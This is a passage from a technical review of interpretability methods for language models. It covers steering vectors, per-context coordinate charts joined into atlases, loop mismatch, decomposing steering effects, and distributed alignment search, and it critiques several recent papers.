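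Comparing the chosen subspace with random subspaces of the same dimension tests whether an effect is specific to it. In Llama 3.2 3B, Tiblias and colleagues found that noise in a fitted two-dimensional subspace reduced accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This control is easy to pass when the intervention removes a subspace instead of adding noise, because a few random directions out of thousands usually contain very little of the activation's variance. A harder control draws random subspaces from among the leading principal components and matches their variance to that of the chosen subspace. Researchers can then compare the chosen and random subspaces on both held-out probe accuracy and the effect of interventions.

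### A plane for each prompt, or a noisy axis

Adding a steering vector often works on some prompts and fails on others. In the peer-reviewed conference paper *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this variation comes from geometry as well as from badly estimated vectors. They assume that all prompts share the same concept directions, but that these directions overlap and each prompt combines them differently.

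For one prompt, let v_d be the difference between its activation with an instruction to express the concept and its activation without one. This difference is the prompt's *central axis*. A general steering vector v then splits into

v = v_axis + v_plane + ε,

where v_axis lies along v_d, v_plane lies in a plane perpendicular to it, and ε is whatever remains. The hypothesis is that v_axis pushes the output towards the concept, while the angle of v_plane within its plane determines whether the push succeeds. Some sectors of the plane help and others hinder, and their position differs between prompts. Since the axis also comes from the individual prompt, only the underlying concept directions are shared.

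To map this structure, Gao and colleagues optimised 20 steering vectors of increasing length for each prompt, then took the first principal component of these vectors as the axis and the next two as the plane. The three components captured 95% of the variance in Gemma 2B, with 79% on the axis alone. Much of this follows from the procedure, because every optimisation started from a multiple of v_d. The average loss varied by 0.51 across angles in the plane, compared with 0.07 for random directions. But directions chosen to lower the loss should affect it more than random ones, and 0.51 is small relative to the average loss of about 39.

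A simpler explanation is that each concept has one shared axis and that v_d is a noisy estimate of it from a single prompt. This would also account for the two main behavioural results. When Gao and colleagues removed the part of v perpendicular to v_d, both the appearance of the concept and the breakdown of the output required greater steering strengths. If v points exactly along the shared axis and its cosine with the noisy v_d is 0.5, projecting v onto v_d halves its length and leaves only a quarter of its original component along the shared axis, so both effects should require greater strengths. They also found that prompts with similar v_d did not respond similarly to steering (correlation −0.034), as expected if the differences between the v_d are mostly noise.

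Repeating the measurements on the same prompt could separate the explanations. A researcher would fit the plane and its favourable sector twice, with different wordings of the instruction and different target sentences each time, and compare the two planes by their principal angles. If each prompt has its own plane, the two fits should agree much better with each other than with fits from other prompts, and adding a push towards the favourable sector should make steering succeed on new outputs for that prompt. If the axis is merely noisy, planes from the same prompt should agree no better than planes from different prompts, and the favourable sector from one fit should not predict success in the other.

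## Fitting separate coordinates for each context and joining them

When neither a fixed axis nor a shared subspace is enough, a researcher can fit a separate coordinate system, or *chart*, in each context and join the charts into an *atlas*. A *transport* is a fitted map that converts coordinates from one chart to another. In the four-item example, size lies along (1, 0, 0) in the chart for context A. The quarter turn fitted earlier carries that axis to (0, 1, 0), which is the correct size axis in B, so B needs no labels of its own.

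We can check whether the charts are consistent by transporting coordinates through several of them and back to the first. If the coordinates come back changed, a reading depends on the route taken, and no single coordinate system can agree with all the transports. This change is called the *loop mismatch*, or *holonomy*.

### Building an atlas from clusters

Javidnia (2026), in *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, a single-author preprint from March, built an atlas for layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct in six steps:

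1. Record about 200,000 activations from encyclopedia articles, web pages and computer code, and sort them into 128 clusters of nearby activations.
2. Link each cluster to the six whose centres are nearest.
3. Find the 32 leading principal components of each cluster u and make them the columns of a matrix B_u. This is the chart, and an activation x has coordinates B_uᵀx in it.
4. For each linked pair u and v, collect the activations whose two nearest cluster centres are those of u and v. Use ridge regression to fit a map T from their coordinates in u to their coordinates in v, then replace T with the nearest orthogonal matrix Q.
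5. Match the same two charts without using those activations, by finding the orthogonal matrix P nearest to B_vᵀB_u.
6. Compute PᵀQ for each pair, which is the identity matrix if the two methods agree, and multiply these matrices around loops of linked clusters.

A cluster is a region of activation space and only a proxy for a context in the ordinary sense. The words of one conversation may fall into many clusters, and one cluster may contain commas from thousands of unrelated texts. Clustering can also miss a change of context completely. The context that represents size s as (5 − s, 0, 0) uses the same four points as A, so clustering would put both in one chart, even though size has to be read in opposite directions in the two contexts.

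The transports also differ from the maps in the earlier sequence of fits, which predict an item's activation in one context from its activation in another. A transport T relates two descriptions of the same activation, so it can't show that a concept has moved or reversed. If an activation lay entirely within the 32 dimensions of chart u, its coordinates in v would be exactly B_vᵀB_u times its coordinates in u, and Q would equal P whatever the activation represented. Apart from noise and the small ridge penalty, Q and P differ only because the part of an activation outside the chart is correlated with the part inside.

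### Three obstacles to a single system

Javidnia describes three obstacles to using one coordinate system everywhere: jamming, shearing and loop mismatch.

*Jamming* means that a cluster has too many active features for the number of dimensions the output is sensitive to. Javidnia learns a set of features for each cluster and estimates how many are active at once as (Σ|zᵢ|)² / Σzᵢ², where zᵢ is the activity of feature i. If three features are equally active and the rest are inactive, this gives 3. A similar formula, applied to the gradients of the model's prediction error, estimates the number of sensitive dimensions. The jamming index is the estimated number of active features divided by the estimated number of sensitive dimensions.

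If k unit vectors lie in r dimensions and k is greater than r, they can't all be perpendicular. The sum of their squared cosines over ordered pairs is at least k²/r − k. For three vectors in a plane, the minimum is 1.5, which they reach when they are 120 degrees apart. Javidnia uses this inequality to prove that features must overlap in 35 of 40 clusters, but first projects the features onto r principal components. This projection can force features that are perpendicular in the full 3,072 dimensions to overlap, so the proof doesn't show that they overlap in the network. The jamming index correlated with measured overlap at 0.63 in Llama, but at 0.03 in Qwen 2.5 3B and −0.08 in Gemma 2 2B.

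*Shearing*, ‖Q − P‖ / (2√k), measures how much the two ways of matching a pair of charts disagree, where k is now the number of dimensions in a chart. It is 0 if the two maps are identical, 1 if one is the negative of the other, and about 0.71 if they are unrelated. Over 173 pairs in Llama, the mean was 0.20 and the maximum 0.37. In a separate test of the measure's stability, one pair scored about 0.70, which contradicts that maximum and is close to the value for unrelated maps.

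### The scale of loop mismatch

Let H be the product of the matrices around a loop. Javidnia defines the loop mismatch as

D = ‖H − I‖ / √(2k)

and gives its range as 0 to 1. But for any orthogonal matrix, ‖H − I‖² = 2k − 2 tr(H), so

D² = 1 − tr(H)/k.

A full reversal has tr(H) = −k, which gives the maximum, D = √2. For a random orthogonal matrix, the trace averages zero, so D is about 1. A value of 1 therefore means the match is no better than random.

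The quantity tr(H)/k is also easier to interpret than D because it is the average cosine between each coordinate axis and the same axis after it has been carried around the loop. The last column below gives this average for a loop with the mean value of D.

| Model and charts | Loops | Mean D | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84 | 0.554 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 0.546 | 0.70 |
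| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61 | 0.690 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, random charts | 84 | 1.002 | 0.00 |

For the last row, Javidnia replaced each cluster's principal components with 32 random directions. The largest value was 1.045, outside the stated range. For the real charts in Llama, the mean stayed between 0.54 and 0.58 when Javidnia changed the number of clusters, dimensions or links. It varied more between layers, from 0.43 at layer 12 to 0.67 at layer 4.

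The comparison with random charts shows that the principal components of neighbouring clusters have something in common. It doesn't show that the remaining mismatch is real, because that would require knowing how much mismatch to expect between charts that should match completely. A suitable control would fit several charts to random subsets of one cluster, where any mismatch must be noise. Resampling the data can't replace this control, because a bias in the method would recur in every resample. Noise inflates at least some of the values. For one pair of charts, shearing fell from 0.074 to 0.040 as the sample grew from 256 activations to 2,736.

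Disagreements between pairs of charts could also produce the loop results on their own. A shearing of 0.20 corresponds to an average cosine of 1 − 2 × 0.20² = 0.92. If the disagreements at successive links are unrelated, these cosines multiply, giving 0.72 after four links and 0.66 after five. Loops of four or five links would therefore give roughly Llama's 0.69 without any further twist.

Multiplying PᵀQ around a loop has a more basic problem. Q maps chart u to chart v and Pᵀ maps back, so the result is in the coordinates of u. The next matrix in the product takes the coordinates of v as input, and nothing converts them. Suppose the charts have two dimensions, and the three matrices around a loop are a rotation of 30 degrees, a rotation of −30 degrees and the identity. They cancel, so D is 0. The signs of principal components are arbitrary, but reversing one in the second chart changes the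 second rotation to +30 degrees. The whole loop then becomes a rotation of 60 degrees, and D rises to 0.71.

Javidnia proves that loop mismatch doesn't depend on the choice of basis, but the proof treats each matrix as a map from u to v, and PᵀQ is not such a map. Multiplying the Q matrices themselves would avoid the problem, since each would act on the coordinates the previous one produced.

### A loop through contexts A, B and C

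Even with transports that fit every item and follow one another correctly, a loop can have a large mismatch. In the four-item example, the quarter turn from A to B sends the size axis (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). It also sends (0, 1, 0) to (−1, 0, 0), the axis in C, so it can serve as the transport from B to C too. The last transport must send (−1, 0, 0) back to (1, 0, 0). At least three orthogonal maps do this:

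| Transport from C to A | Effect of the whole loop | D |
|---|---|---|
| Half turn in the plane of the first two coordinates | none | 0 |
| Reflection that reverses the first coordinate | reverses the second coordinate | 0.82 |
| Half turn about the second axis | reverses the second and third coordinates | 1.15 |

All three fit the data perfectly, because the items in C lie on a line and don't constrain the maps in the directions perpendicular to it. The mismatch comes entirely from those directions. Restricting the maps to rotations doesn't help, since the first and last are both rotations.

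The items themselves return to their starting positions in every case, so a better measure would compare the centred activations of held-out items before and after carrying them around the loop. One can instead limit each chart to the directions in which its data vary, which here means one dimension.

If the same items appear in every context and every transport fits them exactly, the items must all return to where they started. A mismatch along the data's own directions therefore means that some transport fits imperfectly or that different links used different items. If a transport fits imperfectly, the sequence of fits for a single pair of contexts shows more directly what went wrong.

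Poorly determined directions affect the Llama results too. Some of the regression maps T almost erase one of the 32 directions, but the orthogonal matrix Q restores it to full length. When Javidnia kept only the pairs for which T preserves at least 2% of every direction's length, the mean mismatch fell from 0.554 to 0.456, but only 17 of the 84 loops remained, and they may not be representative.

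### Loops in the space of inputs

Another way to make a loop is to change an input gradually until it returns to its starting point. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026) did this with image classifiers in the peer-reviewed conference paper *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*. They placed 12 points on a small circle around each test image, in a plane fitted to the 512 most similar training images. For each step around the circle, they fitted a rotation between nearby activations. They then multiplied the rotations to get H and measured its distance from the identity matrix, ‖H − I‖. They divided this distance by 2√p, where p is the number of dimensions, so their scale runs from 0 to 1.

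Most of the values are too small to interpret. In the first hidden layer of a network that classifies handwritten digits, the mismatch was about 6 × 10⁻⁷. In a similar network, a loop that never left its starting image scored 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, and small loops scored slightly less.

This follows from the printed algorithm, which uses the same neighbouring activations for both ends of a step and centres them in the same way, so it aligns a set of points with itself. The best rotation is therefore no rotation, whatever the network does, and any mismatch is rounding error. When Sevetlidis and Pavlidis chose separate neighbours for the two ends, the mismatch rose to 0.222, which they attribute to the noise of comparing different sets of points.

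They also report that mismatch correlates at about 0.81 with accuracy under adversarial attack, across 20 networks trained in four ways. After they controlled for accuracy on ordinary images, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.28 and was not significant. Mismatch did rise well above the numerical floor in one comparison, where a network whose design disrupts its response to shifted images had a mismatch of 3 × 10⁻⁴, against 8 × 10⁻⁷ for one designed to respond consistently. The printed algorithm should give zero for both, so either the code differs from it or rounding errors were larger in one network. Before anyone can use the method to detect path dependence, it needs to be changed so that it doesn't align points with themselves.

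### Testing loops against reassigned paraphrases

*Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (Grant and Wang, October 2026 preprint) uses "contexts" in a more ordinary sense, to mean different wordings of the same fact. Its framework is a *sheaf*, which assigns a coordinate space to each point in a network and specifies how to compare linked points. Most of the paper uses one set of coordinates for all wordings, but one experiment gives each wording its own set.

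That experiment used 60 facts with five wordings each, from six relations such as countries and their capitals. Grant and Wang linked the wordings of each fact in a ring, and linked the facts within each relation in another ring. They fitted an eight-dimensional chart to each wording, estimated orthogonal transports along the links, and measured ‖H − I‖ on 11 loops. In eight dimensions, this norm ranges from 0 to 5.66, and random maps give about 4.

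They then reassigned wordings at random among facts of the same relation, so that a ring might mix sentences about different countries, and refitted everything. The table compares the two results. The p-value estimates how often reassignment alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the real one.

| Model | Real wordings | Reassigned wordings | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.92 | 2.78 | 0.24 |
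| Mistral 7B | 2.52 | 2.42 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.13 | 2.84 | 0.10 |
| Phi-2 | 3.01 | 2.76 | 0.24 |

The mismatch is clearly lower than for random maps, but reassigning the wordings hardly changes it, so it gives no evidence that the models represent individual facts inconsistently across wordings. The result also shows that a control based on random maps, such as Javidnia's random charts, isn't enough, because a loop mismatch can pass it without depending on the content that the charts are supposed to describe.

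The result doesn't rule out loop mismatch or show that separate charts are useless. Reassignment within a relation preserves whatever the relation's facts have in common, so an inconsistency shared by all questions about capitals would appear in both columns. The test was also weak. With 20 reassignments, its smallest possible p-value was 1/21, or about 0.05. Each chart had only six token activations for eight dimensions, which leaves some directions undetermined, as in the step from C to A. In a further check, the mismatch fell from 3.1–4.4 with two tokens to 2.2–2.8 with six, so noise accounts for part of it. Paraphrases are also supposed to preserve meaning, so testing them provides little evidence about contexts that change how a model treats an item, such as the chakra conversation.

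Grant and Wang report a more encouraging result for loops between layers. For each loop, they compare two wordings at one layer, move to a later layer and compare them again. Across six models, the larger the share of the differences that failed to cancel around these loops, the more random steering tended to disrupt the model's recall of facts (rank correlation 0.90, p = 0.014).

This measure also depends on arbitrary signs. Let d be the difference between the two wordings in the principal components of the earlier layer, and let R be the orthogonal map fitted from those components to the later layer's components. The sum around the loop reduces to d − Rᵀd. Reversing the sign of one principal component at the later layer changes R, and therefore the sum, even though the network has not changed. Grant and Wang acknowledge that they would need more than six models to use the measure for prediction.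 The measure would also have to give the same ranking after such sign changes.

### What an atlas adds to a table of probes

The simplest alternative to an atlas is a table with one probe for each context. The linear field probe of Sarfati and colleagues is close to this and has no transports between its regions. If labels are available in every context, a table may be enough for a monitor. Both the atlas and the table require the user to know which context applies.

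Transports are useful mainly because they can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose w is a probe's weight vector in context A, and Q is a transport to B fitted on the same unlabelled items in both contexts. If the contexts differ by a rotation and a shift, then wQ is the corresponding weight vector in B, and the same Q works for every other concept. For 50 concepts in ten contexts, a table needs 500 sets of labelled examples, while an atlas needs only 50 sets in one context, plus nine transports.

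The nine transports can all start from the same context, which leaves no loops to check. Longer routes are useful only when two contexts have too few items in common for a direct fit. A user who needs one could carry a probe to the same destination through two different sets of contexts, then compare both versions with the original frozen probe and a probe fitted at the destination, scoring all four on a few labelled items there. If both routes give accurate readings, a large mismatch in other directions doesn't matter for that concept. Javidnia leaves tests on practical tasks to future work. Grant and Wang tried to retrieve facts using the directions associated with their loops, but succeeded only 36.3% of the time, compared with 49.1% for random directions in GPT-2.

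Transports have the same weakness as reference items. If the items used to fit Q have changed in meaning, Q moves the probe with them and hides the change. The researcher should therefore fit Q on control items.

For paraphrases, a single shared subspace worked well without separate coordinates for each wording. Grant and Wang selected the 20 dimensions that varied least between different wordings of the same sentence, and used them to pick out the right fact from others of the same relation. On facts not used for fitting, this method was correct 82% of the time on average across eight models, compared with 64% for the full activations. Requiring all wordings of a fact to agree, instead of separate pairs of wordings, added 6.5 percentage points. Closing the chain of wordings into a loop added another 0.5 points, which was not significant in any model.

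## Defining coordinates by what interventions do

Most of the methods so far assign meaning to activations by where they lie, and use interventions only as a check. We can instead define a coordinate by the effect of intervening on it, so that a coordinate means "size" if raising it by 1 raises the size that the network uses by 1. The Jacobian lens follows the same idea but averages effects over many contexts. Measuring the effect separately in each context preserves the differences between contexts.

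Suppose the network in the four-item example outputs the correct size in every context. The table gives the change in its output when we add a vector to the activation of any item:

| Vector added | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| (1, 5, 0) | +1 | +5 | −1 |

The effect of adding v is g·v, where g is (1, 0, 0) in A, (0, 1, 0) in B and (−1, 0, 0) in C. In a real network, g is the gradient of the output, and the formula holds only for small steps.

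Effects have an advantage over cosines because they don't depend on the choice of basis. A change of basis transforms v like a steering vector and g like a probe's weights, so their dot product stays the same. Effects are also measured in the output's units. But different directions can have the same effect. In context A, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 5, 0) both raise the size by 1, and preferring the first because it is shorter requires a metric.

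Interventions can also help determine whether an axis has moved or the items have moved along it. When the largest item lies at the "small" end, adding (1, 0, 0) still raises the size the network uses if the axis is unchanged, but lowers it if the axis has reversed.

Lampinen and colleagues ran a steering experiment of this kind. At the position just before the answer, they fitted a direction that predicts whether the correct answer to a general question is "Yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" in an empty context, but more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras after the chakra conversation. The effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation.

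The reversal suggests that later layers used the direction differently after the chakra conversation. It doesn't show what happened to the factuality axis in the main experiments, because that axis came from a different position, after the answer. A large step can also have the opposite effect to a small one in the same context, so testing several strengths would make the inference more reliable.

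### Three factors in the effect of a small step

The preprint *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) breaks down the effect that a step has on a concept into three factors. It measures how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability the model gives to a list of words associated with that concept. If pᵢ is the probability of word i, and rᵢ is 1 when the word is on the list and 0 otherwise, then the expression of the concept is P = Σrᵢpᵢ.

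A model computes a score zᵢ for each word and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σexp(zⱼ). If J is the Jacobian from the activation to the scores, adding a small vector v changes the scores by approximately a = Jv. Differentiating the softmax gives

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(aᵢ − ā), where ā = Σpⱼaⱼ.

A word therefore gains probability only if its score rises by more than the average. Adding up the changes for the words on the list gives

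ΔP ≈ Σpᵢrᵢaᵢ − (Σpᵢrᵢ)(Σpᵢaᵢ) = Cov(r, a),

which is the covariance between r and a when each word counts in proportion to its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

ΔP ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call these factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment:

- *Capacity*, σ(Jv), is how much the step changes the scores relative to one another, whichever words benefit.
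- *Responsiveness*, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)), because r takes only the values 0 and 1. It is 0.5 when the concept's words have half the probability, about 0.1 when they have 1%, and 0 when they have none or all of it.
- *Alignment*, corr(r, Jv), is positive if the step favours the concept's words and negative if it favours other words.

For example, suppose the next word must be "large", "small" or "round", with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and only "large" is on the list. A step that changes the scores by (1, −1, 0) has a capacity of 0.71, a responsiveness of 0.43 and an alignment of 0.82. Their product, 0.25, is the rate at which the concept gains probability. In a context like C, where the same step changes the scores by (−1, 1, 0), only the alignment changes, to −0.82, and the concept loses probability at the same rate. In a context like B, where the step changes no scores, the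 capacity is 0 and the alignment is undefined.

The formula is a first-order approximation. In the example, it predicts that one step will raise the probability of "large" by 0.25, and the exact rise is 0.28. For a step four times as long, it predicts a rise of 1.0, which would take the probability to 1.25. In a real network, J also changes during the step, which adds further error.

### How much the effective direction varies

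Shafran and Geva tested the three factors on 50 concepts in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They had another language model complete 304 sentence openings, such as "The main takeaway is", once neutrally and once for each concept. Each concept's word list contains every token that appeared in its training completions but never in the neutral ones.

Capacity was concentrated in few directions. Shafran and Geva estimated the effective number of these directions by applying the formula Javidnia used to count active features to the output's sensitivity along perpendicular directions. The median ranged from 23 in Qwen to 47 in Llama, or about 1% of the dimensions. Capacity predicted the overall change in the output well, even for random directions. Directions fitted by a difference of means had 90% more capacity than random ones, while those fitted by linear probes had only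 38% more. A probe can therefore detect a concept along a direction that has little influence on the output.

They computed the direction that best promotes each concept at a given position in a neutral text, then compared these directions across texts and positions. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly perpendicular to each other. In later layers, they were more similar than the best directions for different concepts, but the cosine similarity between same-concept directions stayed below 0.2 in most models.

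A low cosine alone would be weak evidence, since vectors have the same effect if they differ only in parts that don't affect the network. Shafran and Geva therefore also took the best direction from one position and measured its alignment at a second position. Its alignment there was at most 40% of that of the direction computed for the second position, and less than 10% in early layers.

This comparison is strict because a direction computed for a single position can fit everything specific to that position. The donor was also only one other position, so the result doesn't show how well a direction fitted to many contexts would work.

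More seriously, the effective direction can change merely because the next word does. Suppose the listed words for a concept are "trust" and "trusted", and the next word should be the noun in one text and the participle in another. The best direction promotes "trust" in the first text and "trusted" in the second. If the output vectors for the two words are perpendicular and the later layers pass everything on unchanged, the two directions will be perpendicular too, even if the network represents the concept identically in both texts. Comparing only positions where the same listed words are likely would control for this.

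The lists are also rough. The neutral training set has only 243 sentences, so an ordinary word can end up on a concept's list just because none of those sentences contain it.

Shafran and Geva then added the difference-of-means directions to activations in 16,000 web texts and classed each factor as high (top quarter) or low (bottom quarter). Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the concept's expression rose 84% less when only capacity was low and 95% less when only responsiveness was low. When only alignment was low, the direction suppressed the concept. A small step must produce a pattern like this, because its effect is the product of the three factors. The experiment shows that the pattern also holds at the strengths they used.

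Given the low-responsiveness result, an intervention that fails to produce a concept in some context doesn't show that the direction has changed its meaning. It may fail simply because none of the concept's words fit there. To compare contexts fairly, a researcher should match them on P or report the alignment separately.

The effect of an intervention depends on its position in the prompt as well as on context. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", Shafran and Geva tried adding a direction for "green" at each word. Its alignment was 0.88 at the word "green" and only 0.14 at the end of the prompt. The predicted effect on the final answer was 3.2 times larger at "green", even though the output was more sensitive to changes at the end.

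### Choosing a direction and place to steer

These measurements can improve a fixed axis. For each concept, Shafran and Geva averaged the output's sensitivity over many texts and positions, kept the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive, and trained a linear probe confined to that subspace. They steered with this probe and had a language model grade the text for the concept and for fluency. The median score was higher than with an ordinary probe by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Median accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

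The restricted probes improved on ordinary probes, which steer poorly. They often did no better than a difference of means, which is simpler to compute. Still, one subspace averaged over contexts helped, so the sensitive directions in different contexts must overlap to some extent. The grader also judged whole texts instead of counting listed words, which makes this result less dependent on the word lists.

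At each step of generation, Shafran and Geva recomputed the predicted effect of steering at each position and steered only the quarter of positions where it was largest. This beat steering the same number of random positions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. They used the same direction throughout, so only the positions where they applied it varied with context.

Some diagnostics take less computation because they avoid Jacobians. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies the logit lens at each layer and records how often the top word is the correct answer. Across 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering, depending on the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards a continent raised the probability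 of the target word by 0.77. For concepts related to whether a number is odd or even, where the lens accuracy stayed below 0.05, the typical effect was less than 0.01.

Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct the activation before applying the output matrix, which gives three cases:

- If even the corrected activation gives wrong answers, the concept is not yet present and no steering method can work there.
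- If only the corrected activation gives right answers, the concept is present but a difference of means will fail.
- If the uncorrected activation gives right answers, a difference of means should work.

The first rule is too strong, because the nonlinear network could fail for lack of training data. In the second case, Billa attributes the gap to nonlinear encoding, but the concept might instead lie along a linear direction that the output matrix doesn't use. A linear correction would help distinguish these explanations. A concept can also affect the answer through later layers, as when Engels and colleagues changed Mistral's answers to weekday arithmetic problems by intervening on the day's name in early layers.

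The high correlations could also arise because both the diagnostic and the outcome concern the probability of a single next word, and because some concepts may be easier for every model. Lens accuracy in Qwen 1.5B predicted steering in Llama 3.1 8B almost as well (correlation 0.85) as it did within a single model. When Billa compared five differently structured tasks instead of the matched sets, the correlation was only 0.18 and not significant. The diagnostic is therefore a quick way to screen similar concepts, but there is less evidence that it works for comparing dissimilar ones.

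*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, examines broader behaviours, using 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of example were well separated along the steering vector. Seven types of training prompt produced vectors with distinct directions but similar performance. This is possible because only the part of a vector that the network responds to has an effect.

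### Strong effects and stable representations

A representation that strongly influences the output may depend on the prompt's format, while one that is more stable across formats has weaker effects. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found both kinds in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models (*Causality ≠ Invariance*, ICLR 2026). They gave the models examples of seven relations, such as word to antonym or singular to plural, in three formats: question and answer in English, question and answer in another language, and multiple choice.

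Opiełka and colleagues first looked for attention heads that cause the right answer. They used corrupted prompts, in which the examples no longer follow the relation ("house" is paired with "cold", for instance). In these prompts, they replaced one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The summed outputs of the heads with the largest effects form a *function vector*.

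They then looked for heads that represent the relation the same way across formats. For each head, they computed the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts and correlated these cosines with a table of which pairs shared a relation. The summed outputs of the heads with the highest correlations form a *concept vector*.

The two searches found almost entirely different heads, with no overlap between their top fives in any of the four models. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from different formats, whereas concept vectors grouped by relation.

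Formats may differ partly because each one adds its own fixed vector, whatever the relation. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of format had an average cosine of 0.90, so they evidently share a large component across relations. Suppose one format adds (3, 0, 0), another adds (0, 3, 0), and an antonym prompt adds (0, 0, 1) in both. The two antonym vectors then have a cosine of only 0.1, although they represent the relation identically. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would test whether such a shift explains part of the difference. Concept vectors are also stable partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for stability across these same formats.

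Steering provides a more independent test. Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two of translation into French, which normally led the model to translate. They then added a vector for the first relation. The table shows one example in Llama 3.1 70B, where the last word was "salty" and the vectors came from antonym prompts. The numbers are the largest increases in next-token probability, in percentage points:

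| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English question and answer | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French question and answer | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (starts of French words) | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

Function vectors generally had the larger effect when the formats matched. When the formats differed, the output often took on the language or punctuation of the function vector's original format. Concept vectors had more consistent effects, but only when the prompt already contained the relation. With no examples, they had almost no effect, so they seem to strengthen a task that the model has begun to identify.

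Formats with nearly perpendicular function vectors can still share a mechanism. When Opiełka and colleagues inserted head outputs from one format into prompts in another, their search identified the same function-vector heads as before. These heads produce different outputs depending on the format.

### What swapping a weekday shows

In a preprint, David and Fomin used patching to test whether models use the weekday order stated in a prompt. They asked which day follows a given day, under either the normal week or a scrambled one, and replaced the activation at the day's name with that of a different day from the same kind of prompt. Gemma 4 31B then always answered with the day that follows the substitute in the order the prompt specified. Answers matching the other order stayed at the chance level of about 14%.

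Two controls support the result. Random vectors of the same length produced the predicted answer only at chance level, so disturbance alone can't explain it. Inserting the substitute one position away from the day's name worked in the earliest layers but not later. In the larger models, replacing the number in "advance k steps" also changed the answer as predicted in 96 to 100% of cases. Results were less consistent in models with up to 9 billion parameters, where replacing the day worked only in early layers or mainly under one of the two orders.

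The experiments show that the activation at the day's name determines which day the model starts from, and that the context determines which day comes next. They don't show that the model uses the ring-shaped arrangement, because David and Fomin measured the ring at the end of the prompt but patched the day's name, where the activations were still in the normal order. A model could represent "Wednesday" the same way in both contexts and look up its successor in the prompt. David and Fomin acknowledge that replacing a whole activation doesn't reveal which directions matter. A more specific test would change only the position within the ring at the end of the prompt. Engels and colleagues made this kind of change at the day's name, for the ordinary week.

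### Steering that adapts to the context

If the effective direction depends on context, the intervention can depend on it too. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, a preprint, do this by changing the weights of the attention heads instead of adding a vector. Each of the four matrices W in an attention block becomes

W + λABᵀ,

where A and B are narrow matrices that they train and λ sets the strength. The change in the weights is the same for every input. But it alters both how much attention each position pays to the others and what it copies from them, so the resulting change in the activations varies with the text.

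Jafari and colleagues trained one set of changes per model on pairs of better and worse responses for many concepts, with the concept given as an input, and then tested it on new concepts. On AxBench, which combines scores for the concept, the instruction and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, their method beat the best reference method, prompting, in all six models. The smallest gain was from 1.53 to 1.59, and the largest was from 0.97 to 1.62. Their method also did better in all six models on a benchmark for controlling the output language. On a personality benchmark, where every method scored close to the maximum of 5, it scored higher than the best reference method in three models and lower in the other three.

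The training data come from the same source as AxBench, so AxBench is the easiest of the three comparisons. It is also unclear how much of the gain depends on adapting to context. A researcher could test this by averaging the activation change for each concept over many texts, adding that average as an ordinary steering vector, and comparing the results with the method's. A more basic limitation for interpretation is that the method changes behaviour without supplying a number that a person can read and name, so it is an alternative to a steering vector but not to a coordinate system.

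### Learning a subspace by swapping values

*Distributed alignment search* does supply coordinates. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might follow and searches for the subspace that holds one of its variables. For example, a network that adds three numbers might first compute S, the sum of the first two. The search works as follows:

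1. Choose a base input and a source input, such as 1 + 2 + 3 and 4 + 1 + 5.
2. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base input if S had its value from the source input. Here S would be 5 and the output 5 + 3 = 8.
3. Run the network on both inputs to get activations h_b and h_s. Replace only the part of h_b that lies in a k-dimensional subspace:

   h′ = h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b),

   where the columns of P are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace.
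4. Continue the base run from h′. Adjust P by gradient descent to make the output 8 more likely, leaving the network's weights unchanged.
5. Repeat over many pairs, then measure on new pairs how often the network gives the predicted output.

Earlier methods swapped whole neurons and had to try many combinations. Distributed alignment search can also find a variable spread over many neurons, because the columns of P can point in any direction.

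The search can miss a change of context if both inputs always come from the same context. The table shows what happens in the four-item example when P is the first coordinate, the base item has size 1 and the source item has size 4:

| Base item from | Source item from | Activation after the swap | Size the network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | (4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| C | C | (−4, 0, 0) | 4 |
| C | A | (4, 0, 0) | −4 |

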